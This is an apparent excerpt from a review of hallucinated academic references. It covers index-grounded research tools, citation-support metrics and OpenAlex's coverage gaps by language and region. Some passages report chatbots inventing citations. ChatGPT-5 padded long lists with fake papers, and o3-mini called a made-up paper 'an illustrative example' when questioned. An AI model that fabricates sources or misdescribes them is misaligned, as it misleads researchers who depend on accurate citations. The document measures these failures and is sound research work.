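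Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tay thinks human error may have produced these early citations, although the papers come from such poor sources that their dates could be wrong. Invented papers can spread without language models. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing (2017) traced one that about 400 articles had cited back to an example of how to format a reference in the publisher Elsevier's style.

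Once enough papers cite an invented work, a chatbot that searches the web can find what looks like evidence that the work exists. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-5.2 Instant, to locate the Williamson paper. ChatGPT answered that the paper existed and pointed to a web page from another journal that had only cited it. The paid version, which reasons for longer, sometimes identified the paper as fake because it found a post by the supposed authors saying so, but its answer changed with the wording of the question. Newer models may assess such evidence better, but they still have to search a web that contains the false citations, and few invented papers list a real person who has publicly disowned them.

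Chatbots usually don't read the [CITATION] record itself, because Google Scholar blocks automated access. But people see the record, assume the paper is real and cite it in their own papers, which then appear on the open web, where chatbots can read them. Library systems can add to the confusion, because some platforms link every entry in a bibliography to the reader's own library. Clicking on an invented entry brings up what looks like a catalogue record, with an option to request a copy.

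A [CITATION] record for a nonexistent paper can name a well-known venue. Sakai and colleagues found one for a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, but the proceedings contain no such paper. Records for complete documents aren't always trustworthy either. Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, recalls that a fictitious scientist called Ike Antkare became one of the world's most cited scientists on Google Scholar, and that a cat later accumulated citations there.

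### What OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar admit

The indexes behind most of the newer tools seem to avoid the [CITATION] problem. According to OpenAlex's *Citations*, OpenAlex drops references to works it has no record of. Semantic Scholar appears to do something similar, according to Tay. Data in Haupka's *Is Semantic Scholar suitable for enriching references in OpenAlex?* (2025) are consistent with this. For about 37.5 million journal articles, Semantic Scholar counted 994 million references, but only 897 million of them pointed to works in the index. It evidently counts many references without having a record of the cited work, though some of the gap may be due to publishers that withhold reference data.

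This matters more now that some tools, including Undermind and Consensus, follow citations from paper to paper in their longer searches. If the index created records from bibliography entries, a tool could retrieve an invented paper by following a citation to it, and the paper's label would be valid.

(Scopus and Web of Science do keep references that they can't match, but users reach them through separate and fairly obscure search features.)

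Dropping unknown works doesn't prevent bad matches. If an invented reference resembles a real paper, the software may link the two. OpenAlex says its matching is highly reliable when a reference includes a DOI and less so when it doesn't. Google Scholar has the same weakness. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac of a citation in a dental journal. He didn't recognise the reference, whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Such a link makes the real paper look more cited than it is, but it doesn't create a record for the invented one.

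However, it has become easier for a work to get into OpenAlex. Tay wrote that before its latest rewrite, OpenAlex only included works it could match to Crossref, but it was already less strict than that. OpenAlex's *2024 in Review* mentions 6.4 million records from DataCite, a DOI registry that many repositories use, and the addition of the French archive HAL as a source of new works. With the rewrite in November 2025, OpenAlex added about 190 million works from DataCite and thousands of repositories. OpenAlex's *Expansion corpus* describes their metadata as thinner and less reliable, often little more than a title and an identifier, and OpenAlex leaves these works out of search results by default.

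That default doesn't apply to works added later. When OpenAlex now collects a repository record that matches no existing work, it creates a new work with the repository as the only source. Since the November 2025 switch, these works have gone into the main collection of more than 320 million. One passage of the help page still says that only matched records appear there, but two others describe the new rule. The change applies to deposits, not to bibliography entries. Someone has to put a document or a description of one in a repository, but no publisher has to register it.

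The looser rule should improve coverage, since a genuine report in a small Colombian university's archive can now enter the index without a Crossref DOI. It also makes the assumption behind the label check less secure. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found 1,655 false deposits on Zenodo, a CERN-run repository where anyone with a free account can obtain a DOI.

The deposits name two journals that don't exist and give publication dates between 2020 and 2023. DataCite's timestamps show that 99% of the DOIs date from March and April 2026. The most frequent author, with 77 papers, is "Elena Vasquez". Brzozowski and Chung had already noticed this name in a separate experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 4 gave it to about two-thirds of the experts it invented. A check that only tests whether a DOI works would accept all 1,655 because each leads to an actual deposit, even though the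 author, journal and date in the reference would be false.

None of these deposits was in Semantic Scholar as of May 2026. It did contain two papers by "Elara Voss", a name that OpenAI's models often give to fictional characters, one of which had a valid DOI from a conference in North Macedonia. Brzozowski and Chung did not test OpenAlex. OpenAlex takes records from DataCite, and the deposits came after the November switch, so any it has collected are probably in the main collection, where an index-grounded tool could retrieve and cite them.

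## Do index-grounded tools invent fewer references in tests?

In tests, index-grounded tools invent far fewer references than unaided models do. Researchers have found essentially no invented references in the tools' output. But the tests are few and most are small, and in the most detailed one, ChatGPT with web search did equally well as long as its lists were short. The index may therefore explain less of the difference than the tools' makers suggest.

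### OpenScholar and the smaller tests

The earliest results are from 2024, when Aljamaan and colleagues scored the references that AI tools gave for medical questions, on a scale where 11 was the worst result. Rao and colleagues report that ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing both scored 11, while Elicit got the minimum score of 1. The score isn't a percentage of invented references, so it can't be compared with the rates from other tests. Tay reports that in the same study Elicit and SciSpace invented essentially no references, though both got some publication dates wrong and sometimes returned real papers that had little to do with the question.

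Preisler's master's thesis, also from 2024, compared four tools in business administration and found no invented references in the lists from Elicit and SciSpace. Tay calls this early evidence thin and dated, which seems right.

In *Machines like us scientists?*, the cell biologist Schwappach (2025) describes an informal trial that put three cell biology questions to ChatGPT, SciSpace and Scopus AI. ChatGPT's o3-mini model cited a 2006 paper by "Metz W et al" that didn't exist and, when asked about it, said the reference was "an illustrative example". Schwappach mentions no invented references from the other two tools, but three questions are far too few to estimate a rate.

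OpenScholar, a research tool from the University of Washington and Ai2, provides much stronger evidence. Nature published the paper on it in February 2026, but the details here come from the 2024 preprint, *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues). The tool searches 45 million open-access papers, split into about 234 million short passages, for the passages closest in meaning to the question. It then adds abstracts from Semantic Scholar and some results from a web search limited to academic sites such as arXiv and PubMed. A separate model ranks these results and passes the best to the language model, which writes an answer with numbered citations. The language model then reviews its draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises.

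Asai and colleagues also tested how often unaided models invent references. They had the models answer literature questions and list the titles of the papers they cited, then checked whether each title existed.

| System | Invented, computer science | Invented, biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar (8-billion-parameter model) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, unaided | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, unaided | 78.1% | 96.6% |
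| Llama 3.1 8B, unaided | 92.1% | 97.6% |

The preprint's abstract gives 78% to 90% for GPT-4o, and so does Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release about the published version. It's unclear why this range leaves out the 94.8% for biomedicine.

The closest match in the table is OpenScholar and the smaller Llama model, because OpenScholar uses that Llama model with extra training. The rate of invented references fell from over 90% to zero. But the table's rates for unaided models are unusually high. Topaz and colleagues measured 35.9% for the same May 2024 version of GPT-4o on a different task, and newer models do better. Someone who switches from a good current model to an index-grounded tool should expect a smaller improvement than the table shows.

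OpenScholar's design also nearly guarantees its result of zero invented references. Its citations are numbers that point to retrieved passages, so checking that the cited titles exist mostly tests the collection of papers the passages come from. The result is still somewhat relevant to a product people use today, since Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes the report feature in Asta as a descendant of this work.

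Companies disclose less about the design of commercial tools, so testing the tools' output is more useful. Tay took 50 references from Consensus's Deep Search and the top 50 from Undermind reports. He checked them with Scholar Sidekick, a service that looks up a reference's identifier in registries and compares the title, first author, year and journal with the registered details.

The service found confident matches for 93 of the 100 references. Of those, 14 had small errors, usually a wrong year or the name of a preprint server in place of a journal. It flagged the other seven as suspicious, two from Consensus and five from Undermind. Tay checked those by hand, and all seven were real.

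Most of the flagged references had trivial problems. Some papers had changed titles between versions, and "Cite Unseen" was listed as "Unseen" in one record. The three worst cases from Undermind had no DOI, so the service could search only by title. Someone who trusted the software would have reported a 7% fabrication rate for two tools that had invented no references. Automated audits of unaided models can also mistake real references for fabricated ones, though this matters less when the true fabrication rate is 50%.

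### The cardiology comparison

The most informative test is in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues, 2026), which compared ChatGPT-5, Elicit, Consensus, Scite and PubMed on four questions about cardiac resynchronisation therapy, in which a pacemaker coordinates the beating of a failing heart. Two questions concerned established topics and two concerned emerging ones, with one broad and one specific question in each pair.

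The researchers used the free version of each tool between August 2025 and January 2026. They asked each AI tool every question in four wordings and kept up to ten references per answer. For PubMed, they wrote three keyword searches per question. ChatGPT-5 could search the web. Elicit and Consensus searched only their indexes. The researchers set Scite to add results from the open web, so it doesn't count as strictly index-grounded in this test.

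They checked every reference by hand and counted one as invented only if searches for its DOI and title led to no identifiable source. If a title or an author's name was wrong but the paper was still identifiable, they corrected the error.

By this standard, none of the tools invented any references in these short lists. The final sample contained 158 references from Consensus, 154 from ChatGPT-5, 140 from Elicit, 113 from Scite and 105 from PubMed. PubMed's zero was expected because it is a database with no language model writing its results. ChatGPT-5's zero matters much more because it means this part of the study found no advantage for index-grounded tools over a web-search chatbot.

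ChatGPT-5 also gave the most useful lists. Three heart-rhythm specialists rated every paper from 0 to 3 without knowing where it came from, and an average above 2.5 counted as relevant. The median share of relevant papers in a list was 90% for ChatGPT-5 and 20% for Scite, with the other tools in between. The specialists also chose 12 key papers for each question (ten original studies, one systematic review and one meta-analysis). These made up 60% of a typical ChatGPT-5 list and 10% of a typical Scite list, so a list of ten from ChatGPT-5 contained about half of the key papers.

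The wording of the question made no significant difference to these results. The choice of tool mattered most, though PubMed came first on one of the two established topics, where 90% of its results were relevant.

The study can't establish that web search beats an index in general, because all four questions came from one narrow part of cardiology and the researchers ran each prompt only once. The specialists could choose key papers only from the tools' own results and the studies in four published reviews. ChatGPT-5 also favoured well-known work. Its papers had a median of 130 citations, compared with 102 for Consensus, 97 for Elicit, 45 for Scite and 31 for PubMed. That probably helps with finding landmark trials, and would help much less with finding a little-cited survey from a regional journal. As Di Febo and colleagues point out, their design also can't separate the effect of a tool's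 index from that of its ranking.

The researchers then gave ChatGPT-5 a harder task. For each of the four questions, they asked it for as many clinical trials and cohort studies as a high-quality systematic review had included. The lists were 14 and 11 studies long for the established topics and 22 and 12 for the emerging ones. ChatGPT-5 invented ten of the 59 references (17%), nine in the list of 22 and one in the list of 12.

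All ten references that ChatGPT-5 invented came after the eleventh reference in their lists. Only 15 of the 59 references came that late, so it invented two-thirds of those and none of the other 44. In the list of 22, it invented nine of the last 11.

ChatGPT-5 probably ran out of papers it could find and invented references to reach the number in the prompt. Di Febo and colleagues suggest that models invent references when a user asks for more papers than exist, but that can't be quite right here, because the published review had found 22 real studies on the same question. List length may not be the only cause, since this prompt also excluded reviews and set a cut-off date. The list of 14 on an established topic contained no invented references, although only three of its references came after the eleventh.

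The invented references also inflate the number of papers that only ChatGPT-5 found. Di Febo and colleagues count 34 of these, and 25 that both ChatGPT-5 and the reviews found. These add up to 59, so the 34 must include the ten that don't exist. That leaves 24 real papers, of which the specialists rated 12 as relevant. This is still a useful addition to four careful reviews. ChatGPT-5 missed 34 of the reviews' 59 studies, and 18 of those were relevant.

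This second test included only ChatGPT-5, because it had done best in the first. If asked for 22 studies, a tool that can cite only retrieved records would have to return fewer papers or pad the list with real ones that fit badly. Either would be better than nine fakes, but the study didn't test whether Elicit or Consensus would do this.

### How much a zero proves

A tool that invents one reference in 200 will usually produce no fakes in a test of 100 references. A simple calculation gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with finding none.

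Suppose each reference a tool gives has probability *p* of being invented, independently of the others. The chance of finding no invented references among *n* is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a test finds none, the 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

| Test | Output | References | Invented | 95% upper limit |
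|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Consensus and Undermind | 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| Di Febo and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 with web search, short lists | 154 | 0 | 1.9% |
| Di Febo and colleagues | Elicit and Consensus | 298 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Di Febo and colleagues | Elicit, Consensus and Scite | 411 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Asai and colleagues | OpenScholar, computer science | about 965 | 0 | 0.3% |

The OpenScholar row is based on the assumption that the result covers all 100 computer science questions in the benchmark, at the reported average of 9.65 references per answer.

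These limits are probably too low because the references weren't independent. In the cardiology test, the five tools returned 670 references, which included 316 different papers once the researchers removed duplicates within each question. If Elicit and Consensus had each returned the same ten papers for all four wordings of a question, they would have supplied at most 80 different papers between them, and the limit would be nearly 4%. Tay's 100 references have a similar problem because they came from a few long reports.

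The limits also apply only to questions like the ones in the test. The large indexes have good records for computer science and cardiology, almost all of them in English. A tool might do worse where the records are poor or the index contains false deposits.

Even so, a limit of 3% or 4% is well below the 10.2% that Topaz and colleagues measured for the best unaided model. The tasks differ, but the gap is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

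The zeros are much weaker support for a guarantee that every reference is real. If a tool invented 1% of its references, a review with 40 of them would have about a one in three chance of containing at least one fake. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, someone would have to check about 3,000 independent references and find no inventions. Checking that many by hand would be a lot of work, but it's feasible if software checks them first and people examine only the references it flags.

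### The index, the search or the code?

Unlike an unaided model, an index-grounded tool searches before it answers, searches scholarly records instead of web pages, and usually relies on ordinary software to check or write the references. Most of the tests change all of these together, so they can't show which one prevents invented references.

The short cardiology lists suggest that any kind of search may be enough for an easy request. Di Febo and colleagues think web search is the most likely reason that ChatGPT-5 invented fewer references than older models without search. But they did not test ChatGPT-5 with search turned off, and it might have listed ten famous trials correctly without it. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5 without search invented 42.5% of its references, though on computer science topics and often in longer lists.

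Other results suggest that web search helps less reliably. Aljamaan and colleagues gave Bing's chatbot the worst possible score, even though it could search the web. Rao and colleagues found invented web addresses, also in older systems, which shows that a model with a search function can still write things from memory.

The OpenScholar team tried a web-based design early on, combining a model with Google's search data. In the University of Washington's account of the project, Asai recalls that it might cite less relevant papers, rely on a single paper or use a random blog post. These problems concern the choice of sources rather than invented references.

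The nearest thing to an experiment that varies only the source is by Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*. It used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in three set-ups:

- **Web:** the model had only web search.
- **Index, model writes:** the model searched DBLP, the computer science bibliography, and wrote out the reference itself.
- **Index, code writes:** the model searched DBLP and chose a record, and software copied the reference straight from the database into a file.

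Szeider drew 104 papers from DBLP and turned each into a vague description, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". The model had to identify the paper and produce a complete reference. Szeider ran the experiment three times and averaged the results.

| Result | Web | Index, model writes | Index, code writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
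| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Missing details | 11.9% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Incomplete author list | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| False details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

The model stopped introducing false details once it had the index, even when it still wrote the references itself. With web search alone, it had changed the author "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad" and made up page numbers it couldn't find. When the model wrote references from DBLP's records, it still often left out the DOI, volume or page numbers. Software that copied the records directly never omitted them.

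Neither change greatly reduced how often the model picked the wrong paper. In about 15% of cases, it picked a real paper that wasn't the one Szeider had in mind, an error that an existence check would miss. This usually happened because the description fitted several papers.

The experiment has two limitations here. It measured metadata errors, meaning false details in references to known papers, and had no separate category for wholly invented works. The index also had an advantage, since every target came from DBLP and Szeider graded the answers against DBLP's records. If the test had used papers from outside DBLP, the index would have found none of them and web search would have looked better.

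Topaz and colleagues reach a similar view from their test of unaided models. They suggest that a retrieval system should supply the full record so the model has nothing to fill in.

The evidence suggests that search prevents most invented references on easy requests, and that clean index records fix most of the wrong details. The code check probably matters most when a model has run out of good results, as ChatGPT-5 apparently had by the twelfth reference. This is a guess, because no one has run a test with the check off. A better experiment would give one model the same open questions, ask for 10 and then 30 references, and vary the source and the check separately. It would also include questions with little literature, where invention seems most likely.

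### How often real papers fail to support the claim

Unsupported citations are much more common than invented ones in index-grounded tools, but it's hard to say how common. The usual measures are citation precision (the share of citations that support the claim they accompany) and citation recall (the share of claims that their citations fully support). Researchers define both slightly differently, and small changes in the definition can change the results a lot.

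Asai and colleagues used a language model to judge OpenScholar's citations sentence by sentence. On 108 questions that experts had also answered, they got these results:

| Author of the answer | Citation precision | Citation recall | Citations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 44.4% | 41.5% | 6.0 |
| OpenScholar, 8-billion-parameter model | 42.5% | 43.2% | 21.6 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 38.0% | 37.1% | 9.8 |
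| PaperQA2, another research tool | 53.1% | 42.2% | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o, unaided | 0.8% | 0.6% | 3.8 |

OpenScholar's citations did about as well as those of human experts. More than half of each group's citations failed by this measure, which suggests that the measure is too strict. It marks down a citation that supports the claim if the other citations in the sentence already cover it, and it gives a sentence no credit for a citation in the sentence next to it. The comparison with experts is therefore more informative than the percentages.

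The gap between OpenScholar and unaided GPT-4o is real but somewhat exaggerated. When GPT-4o cited a paper that existed, the judge could check the claim only against the abstract, while OpenScholar's citations pointed to the passages it had used. PaperQA2's higher precision came with short answers that cited only about three papers each.

Whether citations support the claims depends less on the index than on the software around it. Asai and colleagues removed parts of OpenScholar one at a time and measured citation F1, which combines precision and recall. With GPT-4o as the language model, the full system scored 39.5 on computer science questions. The score fell to 22.9 when they removed the step that ranks the passages, and to about 31 when they removed either the self-criticism or the final check for missing citations. When they gave the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B model more passages, its score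 dropped to as low as 10.

A later benchmark, *AstaBench* (Bragg and colleagues, 2025), gives better results for current products. It tested research tools on 100 computer science questions. The overall score averages four measures, including citation precision and citation recall (*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, 2026). Elicit scored 85.5 out of 100, SciSpace 84.6 and the best version of Ai2's own tool 88.7. OpenAI's deep research agent, which searches the web, scored 79.4, and Perplexity's scored 67.3.

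Bragg and colleagues attribute the lead of Elicit, SciSpace and Ai2's tool to their citation scores. To reach its overall score of 85.5, Elicit must have averaged at least 71% on citation precision and recall, even with full marks on the two other measures. The true average is probably higher, since full marks on both are unlikely. The same calculation gives at least 69% for SciSpace.

The version of OpenScholar with the small model scored only 58.0 on this benchmark. Ai2's newer report writer, which also draws on Semantic Scholar's papers, scored between 78.5 and 87.7 depending on the language model behind it. These are overall scores, but they again suggest that the index isn't what limits quality here. (Ai2 runs the benchmark as well as making two of the tools in it, so its first place deserves some caution.)

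This way of judging support can miss errors. A language model compares each claim with an excerpt that the tool picks from the cited paper, so a tool can do well by picking a sentence that seems to support the claim out of context. The brain-stimulation example in Undermind's advertisement would probably pass, because the misleading figure is in the abstract.

*ReportBench* (2025) measured how often statements in AI-written literature surveys agreed with the sources they cited. The rate was 78.9% for OpenAI's deep research agent and 72.9% for Google's. Neither agent is index-grounded, and the measure differs from the one in AstaBench, so these figures can't show whether an index reduces unsupported citations.

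Users may not notice invented references. In a blind comparison, 16 experts preferred OpenScholar's answers to those written by other experts 51% of the time, or 70% when it ran on GPT-4o. But when Asai and colleagues examined 59 of the experts' explanations, only 9% mentioned citations. The experts cared far more about how much an answer covered, and they spent about five minutes on each comparison, which left little time to open the sources.

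## Which languages and regions do the indexes leave out?

OpenAlex contains 98.6% of the papers behind one set of clinical guidelines, 55% of the publications in a directory of open-access journals, and 37% of the journals on a list of core Chinese titles. These figures can all be right because each is a share of a different list. No complete list of the world's scholarly literature exists, so researchers compare an index with an outside list, and the result depends heavily on which one they choose.

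### Open-access journals by continent

Maddi, Maisonobe and Boukacem-Zeghmouri made one of the broadest comparisons in *Geographical and Disciplinary Coverage of Open Access Journals*. They searched three indexes for the 62,701 active entries in ROAD, the ISSN International Centre's directory of open-access scholarly publications. (An ISSN is a code that identifies a journal or other serial.)

| Index | ROAD entries found | Share of ROAD | Found in this index only |
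|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 6,157 | 10% | 182 |
| Scopus | 7,351 | 12% | 373 |
| OpenAlex | 34,217 | 55% | 25,658 |

The selective indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, add very little to the inclusive OpenAlex, which lacked only 700 of the entries that either one had. But about 27,800 entries, or 44% of the directory, were in none of the three.

Not all of those are missing journals, because ROAD also lists monograph series, repositories and research blogs, which a journal index has no reason to include. ROAD leaves out subscription journals, which were the original basis of Web of Science and Scopus, so both would probably cover a larger share of a list of all journals. OpenAlex's coverage may be overstated, because Maddi and colleagues counted a journal as covered if OpenAlex had at least six of its publications, however many the journal had issued.

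The gap between OpenAlex and the other indexes is wider for journals that use Open Journal Systems. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck, 2024) cites a 2022 study that found 63.8% of these journals in OpenAlex, 7.2% in Scopus and 1.2% in Web of Science. The Scopus figure is slightly higher than the one Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado report.

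To compare regions, Maddi and colleagues divided each region's share of the open-access journals in an index by its share of ROAD. A value of 1 means the index covers the region as well as it covers ROAD overall. Italy, for example, accounts for 7% of ROAD but only 1.6% of the open-access journals in OpenAlex, a value of 0.23. Since OpenAlex includes 55% of all ROAD entries, it includes only about an eighth of the Italian ones.

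Oceania is the best represented region, with values of 4.30 in Web of Science, 3.39 in Scopus and 1.46 in OpenAlex, which correspond to about 42%, 40% and 80% of the region's entries. Web of Science and Scopus also over-represent Europe and North America and under-represent Africa and Asia. OpenAlex is more even, though Africa and Asia are still below average. South America is well represented in Scopus and OpenAlex but poorly represented in Web of Science.

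Africa is about as under-represented in OpenAlex as in Web of Science, relative to the size of each index. But OpenAlex covers more than five times as many of the journals in the directory, so it should also include about five times as many of the African ones, which would make it more useful to someone looking for African research.

Some of the country results may reflect ROAD's contents more than the indexes' coverage. A country that registers its journals very thoroughly in ROAD can look poorly covered by the indexes. France appears poorly covered in all three, and Maddi and colleagues suspect this is because the directory lists an unusually large number of French publications. Indonesia has more entries in the directory than any other country, possibly because a government rule requires its universities to create open-access journals.

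### How much of each index is in English?

*Evaluating the linguistic coverage of OpenAlex* (Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on language. It compared articles published between 2000 and 2020 and found that more than 96% of those in Web of Science were in English, against 75% in OpenAlex. The share of articles in Korean was 60 times larger in OpenAlex than in Web of Science, and the share in Japanese was 31 times larger. The shares in French and German were only four times larger. Indonesian was almost absent from Web of Science but accounted for more than 1% of articles in OpenAlex.

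The 75% figure comes from OpenAlex's language labels, so a team of 14 people checked a sample of 6,836 articles by hand and identified the language of 5,747. From these, Céspedes and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of OpenAlex's labels were wrong and that only 68% of its articles were in English.

These percentages describe an index's contents, not how much of the research in each language it covers. If 96% of all research were in English, Web of Science would have no language bias. The true English share is uncertain. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) puts it at 80% to 95%, depending on the field, and notes that no index covers all languages comprehensively. Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière (2025), in *A smack of all neighbouring languages*, used Dimensions, another large index, and found that the English share fell from 93.9% in 1990 to 85.5% in 2023. Both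 estimates are probably too high, since the databases they rely on also leave out many journals in other languages. The English share in Web of Science is above even the top of the range, so the index almost certainly favours English.

Pradier and colleagues also found that only Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish grew faster than English over the period. Part of that growth reflects better indexing of journals that already existed.

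### How a wrong label hides a work

Until late 2025, OpenAlex's software guessed a work's language from its abstract, or from its title if the record had no abstract. Many journals in China, Russia and South Korea print an English title and abstract above an article in the local language, and the software labelled these articles as English. Céspedes and colleagues estimate that it mislabelled about 5.5 million Chinese, 4 million Russian and 3.6 million Korean articles this way. The software couldn't label Serbian articles correctly because Serbian wasn't among the 55 languages it recognised.

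On these estimates, a researcher who limited a search to Russian would have missed about two-thirds of the Russian articles in OpenAlex. An unfiltered search could have found them through their English abstracts. Someone who limited a search to English would have received some articles in languages they couldn't read.

A low overall error rate can conceal a large discrepancy in one language. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (Mongeon, Hare and colleagues, 2025) compared 5.9 million articles that were in both OpenAlex and Web of Science. The two indexes recorded different languages for only 0.6% of them, but Web of Science labelled 3,915 of the articles as Chinese, while OpenAlex labelled 394.

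The rate of mislabelling varies a lot by country. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, sampled works that OpenAlex had labelled as English and read the full texts. Of those that came from CNKI, China's largest database of journal articles, 99% were in Chinese. The error was also fairly common in papers by Indonesian researchers but rare in those from France and South Korea. The Korean result seems to conflict with the estimate of 3.6 million mislabelled articles, possibly because Zheng and colleagues sampled only papers whose records listed a Korean institution, and many records of local-language papers list none.

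OpenAlex has since replaced its language-detection software, in the rewrite it launched in November 2025. According to OpenAlex, many more works now have a non-English label, and some languages appear in the index for the first time. Staff checked a sample of works whose label had changed and found the new label right in the vast majority of cases. The announcement gives no accuracy figures for Chinese, Russian or Korean. Even a much better detector may fail when the record contains only an English title and abstract.

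### African journals and the missing DOIs

A tool's answer can leave out a study because the index doesn't include the journal, includes the journal but not that article, or has a record of the article that is too poor for a search to find. Comparisons of journal lists detect only missing journals, so they can make an index look more complete than it is.

Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck identified all the journals they could that were based in Africa. They then counted those journals' individual publications from 1996 to 2022 in the three indexes and in African Journals Online (AJOL), a platform that hosts journals from 39 African countries.

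| Source | African-based journals | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAlex | 3,511 | 1,055,096 |
| Scopus | 589 | 392,625 |
| Web of Science | 434 | 357,879 |
| AJOL | 739 | 205,029 |

Among African publications with a DOI, OpenAlex had about 97% of those in Scopus and Web of Science, and 98% of those in African Journals Online (AJOL). Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck matched the records by DOI, so they couldn't check the 54% of AJOL publications that don't have one. Overall, OpenAlex had at least 93,225 of AJOL's 205,029 publications, or 45%, and at most 99%. The true share is probably well below 98%, because OpenAlex relies heavily on Crossref and is more likely to miss works without a DOI.

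Even complete coverage of AJOL would leave gaps, since AJOL has relatively few journals in African languages. Journals based in Africa also publish research from elsewhere. When Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck checked 30 articles by hand, most of the author names OpenAlex had misspelled were Chinese.

OpenAlex's much larger total includes many records without abstracts. About 585,000 of the African publications with a DOI were in OpenAlex but in neither Scopus nor Web of Science. Only 62% of these had an abstract, compared with 93% of those that were also in at least one of the other two indexes. A tool that ranks papers by their abstracts would therefore have little more than a title to use for nearly 225,000 works. Although OpenAlex lists these works, a question about dengue won't match a title such as "Water storage practices in three districts".

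Only 31% of the publications found solely in OpenAlex had any references on record, compared with 85% of the others. A tool that follows citations from paper to paper would often find no references to follow from the OpenAlex-only publications.

### Chinese journals

The most detailed figures are for China. In *Beyond openness*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,987 Chinese-language journals that Peking University Library had selected as the core journals of their fields. They compared OpenAlex's holdings in November 2024 with those of Wanfang, a commercial Chinese database. OpenAlex had 734 of the journals (37%), but only 24% of the articles that Wanfang listed for those 734.

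Both figures varied widely by discipline. The table leaves out six of the 19 disciplines, mostly broad or very small categories.

| Discipline | Core journals | Share of journals in OpenAlex | Share of articles, within those journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological sciences | 44 | 70% | 31% |
| Medicine and health | 253 | 64% | 19% |
| Agricultural science | 143 | 59% | 28% |
| Astronomy and earth sciences | 101 | 47% | 29% |
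| Environmental and safety science | 29 | 41% | 24% |
| Industrial technology | 446 | 34% | 27% |
| Language and writing | 34 | 32% | 11% |
| Economics | 156 | 30% | 21% |
| History and geography | 37 | 24% | 9% |
| Philosophy and religion | 37 | 19% | 34% |
| Arts | 32 | 16% | 9% |
| Politics and law | 66 | 15% | 18% |
| Literature | 37 | 8% | 10% |
| All 19 disciplines | 1,987 | 37% | 24% |

Counting journals can overstate how much an index covers. OpenAlex had nearly two-thirds of the core medical journals but lacked four out of five of the articles in them. Across all disciplines, if the missing journals published about as much as the included ones, OpenAlex would have had roughly 9% of the articles in the journals on the full list. The 55% that Maddi and colleagues found for ROAD is also a share of journals, so OpenAlex's share of the articles could be much lower.

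Some of the articles that Zhang and colleagues could not find by ISSN were in OpenAlex. A second search by DOI found 192,108 articles that the first had missed, mostly because OpenAlex had linked them to a journal entry with no ISSN. The number is small compared with the millions of absent articles, but a search limited to a particular journal could easily overlook these articles.

OpenAlex's records of Chinese articles were often incomplete or wrong. Only 27% of the articles had a DOI there, and only 7% had any references listed. Wanfang had a DOI for 72% of the articles that Zhang and colleagues could match. In the largest group of matched articles, OpenAlex had the right number of authors for only 15%. Where the number was wrong, OpenAlex had usually recorded only the first author, and an index-grounded tool that copies such a record will leave out the co-authors. OpenAlex also dated a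 2012 paper on the compound genistein to 2026, so a search limited to the 2010s would have missed it.

These gaps seem to come mainly from limited access to data. Most Western publishers register DOIs with Crossref, which lets anyone download its records. China has its own registration agencies, which collect less information and don't offer their records in bulk. OpenAlex therefore got much of its Chinese data from web pages, especially CNKI's.

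OpenAlex proved to be an unreliable source. Its count of English-labelled publications from China rose steeply after 2000, matched the United States count in 2011, and then fell sharply until 2016. Web of Science and Scopus show steady growth over the same years, so Zheng and colleagues looked for the error.

They first considered whether OpenAlex had mistakenly assigned foreign institutions to China. They found 301 supposedly Chinese institutions that had papers in 2011 but none in 2016, and checked the 50 with the most papers. All 50 were in China, so this explanation failed.

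Zheng and colleagues found that more than 4,500 journals had papers in OpenAlex for 2011 but none for 2016, and that 92% of those papers had come from CNKI. CNKI had supplied 60% to 70% of the Chinese publications in the sample between 2003 and 2011, but almost none by 2016. When they removed all the CNKI papers, the rise and fall disappeared.

They think CNKI may have restricted access from abroad, which would have stopped automated collection of its pages. The evidence is circumstantial, but data from Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. More than 94% of the Chinese articles Zhang's team found in OpenAlex had come from Microsoft Academic Graph, a discontinued index that OpenAlex used as its starting point, and OpenAlex had added very few since.

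The gap therefore varies with publication year. OpenAlex could have a fair number of Chinese-language studies on a topic from 2010 and hardly any from 2018, and a reader might wrongly conclude that Chinese researchers had lost interest. Despite its inclusive policy, OpenAlex even had fewer publications from China than Web of Science did for 2016 to 2020.

### Latin America's own indexes

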